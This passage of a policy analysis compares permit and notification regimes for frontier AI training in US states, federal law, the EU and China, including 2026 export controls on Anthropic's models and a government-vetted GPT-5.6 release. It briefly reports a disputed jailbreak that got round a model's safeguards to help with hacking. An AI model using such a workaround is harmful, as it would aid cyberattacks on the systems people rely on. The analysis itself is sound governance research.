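Existing law comes closer to supporting notification than permission. In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report large training runs, under an order that President Trump later revoked. Mark and Scher doubt that the act is a safe basis for AI regulation. They write that even if its power to collect information covered reports of large runs, this would not necessarily let the government restrict a release. A president without a cooperative Congress therefore has a legal reason to require notice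 rather than permission, but this reason doesn't apply to legislators, who can write a statute that requires permission.

Mark and Scher consider slow rulemaking a bigger obstacle to approval than the Constitution. A significant federal rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days in public comment, and up to 90 more days in a final review. These steps can take as many as 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. The example company takes 244 days from fixing its compute plan to releasing its model.

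The delay would affect changes to the licensing criteria, not each application, but AI criteria may need to change often. Congress could shorten the delay by exempting the agency from White House review or from public comment. An agency that updates a notification threshold faces the same delay, so the slowness counts against detailed federal rules of any kind.

### State power and the federal override

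Because the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, courts also stop state legislatures from favouring local businesses or placing burdens on trade that clearly outweigh the local benefits.

A condition on release would probably survive a constitutional challenge. In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all of the farms were in other states. A training permit is harder to defend when the chips and engineers are elsewhere, because the state would be regulating work done entirely outside its borders. New York's law avoids this problem by covering only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, and California could have limited a permit in the same way.

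The other limit is federal law, which overrides conflicting state law. An executive order Trump signed on 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules may override some state AI laws.

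None of this had become a statute by late November 2026. The pressure has still had an effect, since Colorado rewrote its AI law in May, before a court could rule on suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state law. It is probably right about the president, since an order to sue isn't a law that a state can violate.

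Congress could preempt state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reported in June on a draft from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte. Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. On 19 November, Trahan's office published a summary calling for "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Democrats take control of the House in January.

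The ban's three areas describe SB 53 and the RAISE Act better than they do a training permit. A state permit based purely on security might fall outside the ban, while a new duty to publish risk assessments would fall inside it. If federal law only set a floor, a permit might survive as the more protective law, although it is unclear who would decide whether it was. The threat of a federal override is therefore a reason to be cautious about any state rule, and doesn't favour notice over permission.

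The executive order also came too late to explain most of the choices. California dropped SB 1047's ban on risky training runs in 2024, and Newsom signed SB 53 more than two months before the order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order but doesn't appear to have cited it as a reason for the changes she wanted.

### The EU's basis in market law

The AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to harmonise national rules so that products and services can move freely within a single market. In keeping with this, it applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the Union market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). One could argue that such a law can't license a training run, because the run may never lead to a sale.

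The EU's chemicals law, REACH, weakens this argument. It was passed under the same treaty power, and it requires companies to register many substances before manufacturing them and to get authorisation before using some of the most dangerous ones. The treaty can therefore support controls on what happens inside a factory if differing national controls would otherwise distort the market. EU legislators could have made a similar case for data centres.

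They would have had more trouble with a permit aimed at weapons or espionage, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. That would limit the Commission's grounds for refusing a training run, but wouldn't rule out a permit based on public safety. The market basis is also an outsider's explanation for the Act's design, since none of the three institutions had formally proposed a training permit for legal advisers to reject.

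### Too few officials

A permit office with too few staff would either delay companies or approve runs that nobody had examined properly. The AI Office's safety unit, which deals with the most capable models, is small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in July 2026. The Commission told a member of the European Parliament that there were more than 40, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

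Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It lists another 22 that it believes fall below that threshold but can't confidently rule out. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the true total is surely higher by now. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

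| Models above 10^25 FLOP | Number | Models per person with 40 staff | Models per person with 36 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified by Epoch AI | 33 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Including the uncertain ones | 55 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Low forecast for the end of 2028 | 103 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| High forecast for the end of 2028 | 306 | 7.7 | 8.5 |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had roughly 2,800 employees in recent years and oversees about 94 operating power reactors, which is about 30 employees per reactor. The AI Office's safety unit has about 1.2 people for each of the 33 models Epoch AI counts. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the commission also supervises nuclear waste and medical isotopes and inspects each reactor for decades. But even at a tenth of the commission's ratio, the unit would need about 100 people.

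A training permit office would process new runs, however, not existing models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026 and 30 a year later. With 20 new runs a year, 40 officials working on nothing else could spend two years of staff time on each. The projection passes 200 models by the start of 2030, or about 57 new runs a year from 2027 through 2029. That would leave about eight months of one official's time for each run. These figures leave out runs that fail or that companies never announce, but the office would receive applications for those too.

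Legislators could control the workload by raising the threshold as the largest training runs grow. In Epoch AI's median projection, only about 11 notable models released in 2030 will have used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Forty people could manage a permit system that covered just these models. But a model could then become exempt because a competitor had trained a bigger one, even though the exempt model was no less dangerous than before.

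Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Office's safety and regulation units together have 71 people, and that the Commission expects about 40 more posts during 2027. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, puts the expansion at 38. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

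Filling the posts may be harder than funding them. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that when the Office had about 125 staff, it still lacked a head of its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. The Office has since appointed the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate as adviser.

Staff shortages are a stronger argument against requiring permission than against requiring notification, because developers can't proceed until the agency answers their applications. Shortages weaken a notification law too, since notices that nobody reads don't protect the public. But governments decide how many people to hire, and New York already charges large developers for the cost of its new office. A shortage is a good reason to delay a permit requirement until the agency is ready. It can't have been a direct reason for the AI Act's design, because negotiators settled the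 design in December 2023, before the AI Office existed.

### Relocation, China and incumbents

In August 2024, OpenAI wrote to Senator Wiener that SB 1047 would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Wiener replied that the bill would apply to any company doing business in the state, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters to Texas.

That reply works for a rule about release but less well for a training permit, because a company can rent chips almost anywhere but can't move its Californian customers. If California required a permit only for training runs inside its borders, the example company could train in Nevada and still sell in San Francisco. A state could close this gap by banning the sale of models trained without a permit, but that would test the limits of its power over work done in other states. The EU could impose such a ban more easily, but developers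 might then skip the European market.

A serious objection to a training permit required by only one state or region is that developers could move the run elsewhere. A federal permit would be harder to avoid, because developers would have to move the run abroad.

At the federal level, the worry is competition with China. Altman put this most bluntly in May 2025, when he warned that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. His warning carries some weight because he had asked for licences two years earlier. His argument also applies to training, if a permit takes long enough. If the example company filed on 14 January, a thirty-day standstill would not delay training, since it would end 16 days before the planned start. The 90-day decision period discussed for the EU could delay training by 44 days, and a permit with no deadline could delay it indefinitely.

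Mark and Scher argue that requiring approval would strengthen American competitiveness by helping to keep valuable technology from rivals. This argument is most convincing for a permit's security requirements. If foreign thieves steal a company's weights, the company loses its lead, and a permit that required good protection could prevent that. The argument is less convincing for other requirements, such as a review of the company's testing plans, which would take time and protect no secrets.

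European officials have a similar fear. According to New York Times reporting that Uuk summarises, worries about competitiveness have slowed the AI Act's implementation. The same reporting says that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided by September 2026 whether to tighten regulation, because doing so could cause economic and geopolitical harm if other countries don't follow. These worries concern rules much lighter than a permit. The competition argument can be made against any rule, since every rule imposes a burden that a rival may not face.

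Another argument against licences is that they protect incumbents. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, argued in 2023 that large companies were using fears of human extinction to promote burdensome licensing that would hurt open-source competitors. Established companies can afford the lawyers a licence requires and already know the officials. A licensing requirement can keep a newcomer out of the market, whereas a reporting duty only raises its costs.

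For now, the compute threshold deals with much of this objection. A run of 10^26 FLOP on the example company's chips costs about $112 million at $2 per chip-hour, and a newcomer that can pay this can probably afford an application. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover smaller companies and the objection will get stronger. Its strength also depends on whether a permit covers a company or a single run. Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 outline would have licensed companies, which favours those that already have a licence, while a permit for each run would require Google to apply every time, as a newcomer would.

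The companies' behaviour doesn't fit Ng's theory very well. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, which they might have welcomed if they had expected it to keep competitors out. But SB 1047 wouldn't have required developers to get a licence, so their opposition is only indirect evidence of what they would think of a law that did.

### Whether information must come first

The most defensible reason for starting with transparency is that legislators don't yet know enough to write good binding rules. The California Report on frontier AI made that case for SB 53, and Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill would have the Energy Department test models before Congress decides on licensing. This argument is about what should come first, so it leaves open the possibility of requiring permission later.

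The argument for starting with notification would be more persuasive if the laws collected the information a later permit system would need. To judge whether permits can rest on forecasts, officials would want companies to file predictions of a model's dangerous abilities before training it, then compare them with the finished model. None of the three enacted laws requires this, so after five years of filings officials might still not know how well developers make such predictions.

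They would also lack evidence about how companies make decisions. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that safety work involves judgements about what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. Providers don't have to disclose these as decisions, so an official with full access to a model could still miss them. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make different companies' answers comparable without prescribing any of them. That record would be very useful to an agency that later had to set a pass mark for permits.

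Informal contact fills some of the gap. The European Commission writes that its AI Office received information from providers and held technical dialogues with them in the year before enforcement began. But these exchanges are confidential, so legislators in California can't learn from them. The Commission also found the companies' voluntary documents about the 2026 hacking incidents insufficient.

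No enacted law specifies what finding would justify stronger rules. California's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions every year, and New York's new office must report from 2028, but nobody has to act on the results. So far, an accident, the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, has done more than the filings to change minds. It fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, but Newsom's order on emergency shutdowns, the New York bill on limiting compute and the Californian proposal for "speed limits" all followed it.

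Requiring information before requiring permission is sensible if the harm is small enough to learn from. If a country could not recover from the harm, its legislature would need some way to act on forecasts. The case for starting with information is a reason to postpone permits rather than reject them in principle, and it weakens each year that the laws fail to produce the relevant evidence.

### Lobbying, and what the record can't separate

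AI companies and investors have lobbied hard against duties much lighter than a permit. In 2022, OpenAI told EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents Time magazine published the following year. In June 2023, more than 150 executives, including leaders of Siemens, Renault and Heineken, warned in an open letter that the European Parliament's draft would endanger Europe's competitiveness. In California, OpenAI wrote a letter opposing SB 1047, the International Center for Law & Economics issued a coalition letter against it, and eight of the state's Democrats in Congress asked for a veto.

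The spending has grown since. Leading the Future, a political fund, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million committed by backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. That autumn it chose as its first target Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was running for Congress. Some donors support regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

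These sums show that the industry cares about AI laws and can punish legislators who oppose it. But lobbying didn't remove a training permit from any of the four measures, because none ever contained one. It might still have discouraged sponsors from proposing permits, if they expected a bill with one to fail, but that kind of influence leaves few documents.

The other reasons politicians have given publicly were objections to the bills in front of them, not to requiring a permit before training. Newsom objected to using size as a measure of danger, Hochul wanted more specific duties, and France, Germany and Italy argued that the risk lay in how people use AI. Wiener did say that he had turned licences down. He may have thought they were bad policy or that a bill with a licence would never pass, and either belief would have led to the same bill.

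Outsiders infer that pressure decided the matter. Mowshowitz suspected that lobbying or presidential ambition motivated Newsom's veto, and Berman and Oberfield reported that technology companies pressed Hochul to soften the RAISE Act. Both accounts are plausible, but a governor who honestly thought a bill was badly designed would also have listened to the companies and weakened it.

The June 2024 amendments to SB 1047 are the hardest case to explain, because they removed the only rule in any of the measures that could have forbidden a training run. The Assembly committee gave no reason. It may have doubted that developers could judge the risk in advance, disliked the rule's wording or given in to industry, and the deletion alone doesn't show which.

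Events in Congress in 2023 provide a partial test of the lobbying explanation. OpenAI's chief executive asked Congress to require licences, and two influential senators from opposite parties agreed, but they produced only an outline of a bill. Opposition from OpenAI can't explain that. Other companies' objections might, and so might the fact that Congress passes few technology laws of any kind.

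## Government control over releases without a permit to train

The state laws let developers judge whether their models are safe enough to release. EU law does the same at first, but the Commission can restrict a model later. In the summer of 2026, the US government nevertheless forced two models off the market and approved the first customers for a third. It had no frontier AI statute to rely on, so it used an export rule to remove the first two models and a request to vet the third's first customers.

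### Early access under the June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It concerns models with advanced hacking abilities and gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of those abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer has to ask the US government whether the order covers its model, whereas it can work out for itself whether it must notify the European Commission.

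The order also required the agencies to design a voluntary framework. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and officials may help choose those partners. The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If the example company gave partners access on 1 August 2027, a month before its public release, officials could have the model from 2 July. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden read the order as a signal that models with advanced hacking abilities may require closer coordination between companies and the government, even though the framework is voluntary.

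The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models, which also rules out a training permit. But the disclaimer covers only the section on frontier models. Another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers and provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court. A developer therefore could not use the disclaimer to defeat a Commerce Department order.

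The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework could miss dangerous models if developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short.

President Biden's 2023 order required developers to notify the government before very large training runs and to share their safety test results. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* notes that the order did not encourage them to hand over the models themselves. Since Trump rescinded the order, federal policy has moved from compulsory notice before training to voluntary access before release. In a social media post quoted by King & Spalding, the White House denied that it was overseeing models at all, saying that doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

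### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Ten days after the order, on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement also covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not separate its users by nationality at short notice.

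The letter gave no details of the security concern. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's account, which came from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. A trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards that Sacks said could help someone operate a cyberweapon. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls when the company refused.

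Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the same discovery as trivial. The company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic added that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all new frontier releases.

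The public evidence doesn't show which side was right about the danger. Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government before the launch, but this cooperation did not protect the company. In its statement, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute set out a fair and transparent process.

The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let certain trusted partners, including organisations that defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5, and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for that model. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic said in a notice, reproduced by Willison (2026), that it would begin restoring access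 the next day.

The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added safeguards by the time the government lifted the controls. But Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Other developers therefore learned that the government could withdraw a model, but not how to avoid this.

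### The legal power and the routes of appeal

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately and without public consultation. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

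The letter cited two powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in the export regulations, applies when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second power is an odd basis for the rule, because the rule also shut out Canadians.

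It is less clear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department treated remote use of cloud software as outside its export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under those rules, which would have been unnecessary if the rules already covered it.

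Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's likely reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay compares this with ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that machines run, but the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. By the same reasoning, each answer from a model shouldn't count as an export of the model just because distillation is possible.

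Rozenshtein finds the government's authority at least plausible. If a model's answer contains information needed to build or use a controlled cyberweapon, that answer might be controlled technology. This could justify blocking dangerous answers, but the letter restricted the whole model. The legal case for control is strongest for the weights, which ordinary users never receive, and weakest for remote access, which the letter cut off.

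Anthropic could have applied for a licence, and the export regulations let companies appeal many decisions to a senior official in the same department. Going to court is harder because the 2018 act exempts export decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger generally has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

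Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, challenged the directive in court on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its statutory authority. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide. Mark and Scher's first condition for a constitutional licensing law was a clear standard for refusal, and the letter contained none.

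### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. The offices cited security concerns and wanted time to build a system for testing new models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

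OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave about 20 companies access to the three versions of GPT-5.6, the most powerful of which was Sol (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI presented the arrangement as voluntary and wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. But Altman wrote in a memo to employees, quoted by Quartz (2026), that officials were approving access customer by customer. The company also said that this kind of vetting should not become the long-term default.

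The government cited no legal power, and because it issued no order, OpenAI had nothing to appeal. OpenAI could have refused the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

The restrictions ended on 8 July, and Forlini (2026) dates the full launch to the next day. Reporters described this as a green light, but a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of a release were entirely up to the company (*Scoop*, 2026).

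The limited release controlled who could use GPT-5.6 but did not limit what OpenAI did with its models internally. That same month, Sol was involved in the Hugging Face breach.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government has created a licensing system in all but name. His fuller argument is in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which he wrote for the center in August. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare in October, focuses on what the public still doesn't know about the system.

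Conner concedes that no single step created a licence, but argues that the government had set standards for models, decided who could use them first and influenced when the public got them. In Conner's view, the government's treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, so later cooperation was "voluntary" in name only. Without public rules, a president could also hold back one company's model and clear a competitor's. Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but wants Congress to define that power and require disclosure and access to the courts.

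Some writers on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the June order as creating a preapproval regime in practice. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that officials who can block a company's revenue can extract concessions unrelated to safety.

The administration answers that the order prohibits mandatory licensing and that companies choose to cooperate. This is legally correct for OpenAI, which would not have broken any known rule by releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Just Security adds that a mandatory preclearance rule would need statutory authority, and that the order doesn't invoke any.

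Conner is right about June in practice. OpenAI had planned an open launch but gave it up two weeks after the government cut off a competitor that had refused a similar request. Altman called the change "bad news". Anthropic faced a formal requirement, since its models needed a licence.

However, two cases are weak evidence of a lasting system. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable abilities. The government was also already fighting Anthropic in court over a Pentagon decision to label the company a supply chain risk, so the June letter could have been part of that dispute. Google's decision to give officials early access to a model in July is as consistent with the administration's description as with Conner's.

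The framework might settle the question, but the government has kept it secret. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an official said in early August that it was final. In October, Conner's unanswered questions included which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an American developer could face conflicting instructions, because the European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it.

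Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published hacking test would help developers train for it. Tech Policy Press proposes keeping the test classified but publishing the threshold that triggers a review, as the government already does when it controls chips by their processing speed.

### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of the AI developer xAI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI.

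The accord has four layers: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* notes that the accord left room for later federal legislation.

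On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines. By 31 December, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also reports January dates for board reviews. *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese financial news report, adds that the companies will publish a plan for technical controls on cyber and biological risks by the end of the year.

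Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty under the accord for missing a deadline. The audits could still add something to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, neither of which requires one. Their value will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and whether they publish their findings. An auditor might examine a model during training, but the accord gives no official authority over the training run. The example company hasn't signed the accord, so it has made no commitments under it.

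### China's filing rule

China's control before release is more settled. Its interim measures on generative AI have applied since August 2023 to services for the public in China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

This filing rule works like a permission requirement, although on paper it looks like registration. A provider cannot launch a service until the regulator accepts its filing, and the regulator can refuse it after examining the service, including how it answers politically sensitive questions. The James Madison Institute likewise describes the rule as a licensing regime that gives the government a veto over which AI products its citizens can use.

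The measures do not cover companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. The example company could complete its 100-day run there without filing under this rule, and would need the regulator's acceptance only to offer the model to the public.

| Measure | Legal form | Practical effect | Point of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Voluntary access, with no duty to notify | Unclear, because the framework is secret | Before release to partners |
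| Letter to Anthropic | Permission | Permission; all users lost access | Access by foreign nationals |
| Request to OpenAI | None | Close to permission for about two weeks | First customers and public release |
| September accord | Voluntary promises | Companies supervise themselves, with outside auditors | Companies' own safety controls |
| China's filing rule | Assessment and filing | Permission | Launch of a public service |

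### Effects on the decision to train

A company that expects trouble at release may change its plans before training. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* suggests that the American review could influence how developers build their models. Such a company might leave material about hacking out of its training data, or design its safeguards earlier. The order also lets developers ask officials whether a model "under development" is covered, so they could begin talking to the government during training.

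Delays like those of 2026 would probably not stop the training run. Anthropic's models were offline for about 19 days. If the example company lost all its revenue for that long, it would lose about $104 million, less than a third of the $336 million it might spend on computing power. Its actual loss would be smaller because customers could keep using its older models.

A permanent ban would matter more. Suppose the company expects the new model to bring in $1 billion after all costs except computing power. If a banned model earned nothing, the run would still make money on average unless the chance of a ban exceeded about 66 per cent. Even then, the company might want the model for its own engineers, which none of these restrictions on customers would prevent. By the time officials reviewed the model in July, the company would already have spent the money on computing, so a refusal would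 mainly affect its decision about the next run.

The power used against Anthropic could interfere with training more directly. Rozenshtein notes that a control on weights would apply to employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, including some of the researchers needed to fix a dangerous model. If the Commerce Department sent the example company such a letter in April 2027, the company might have to remove foreign engineers from the half-finished run, and could have to pause it if too few of the remaining staff knew how to manage it. The department would first need to know about the run, and because Trump rescinded Biden's order, no federal rule requires the company to report it.
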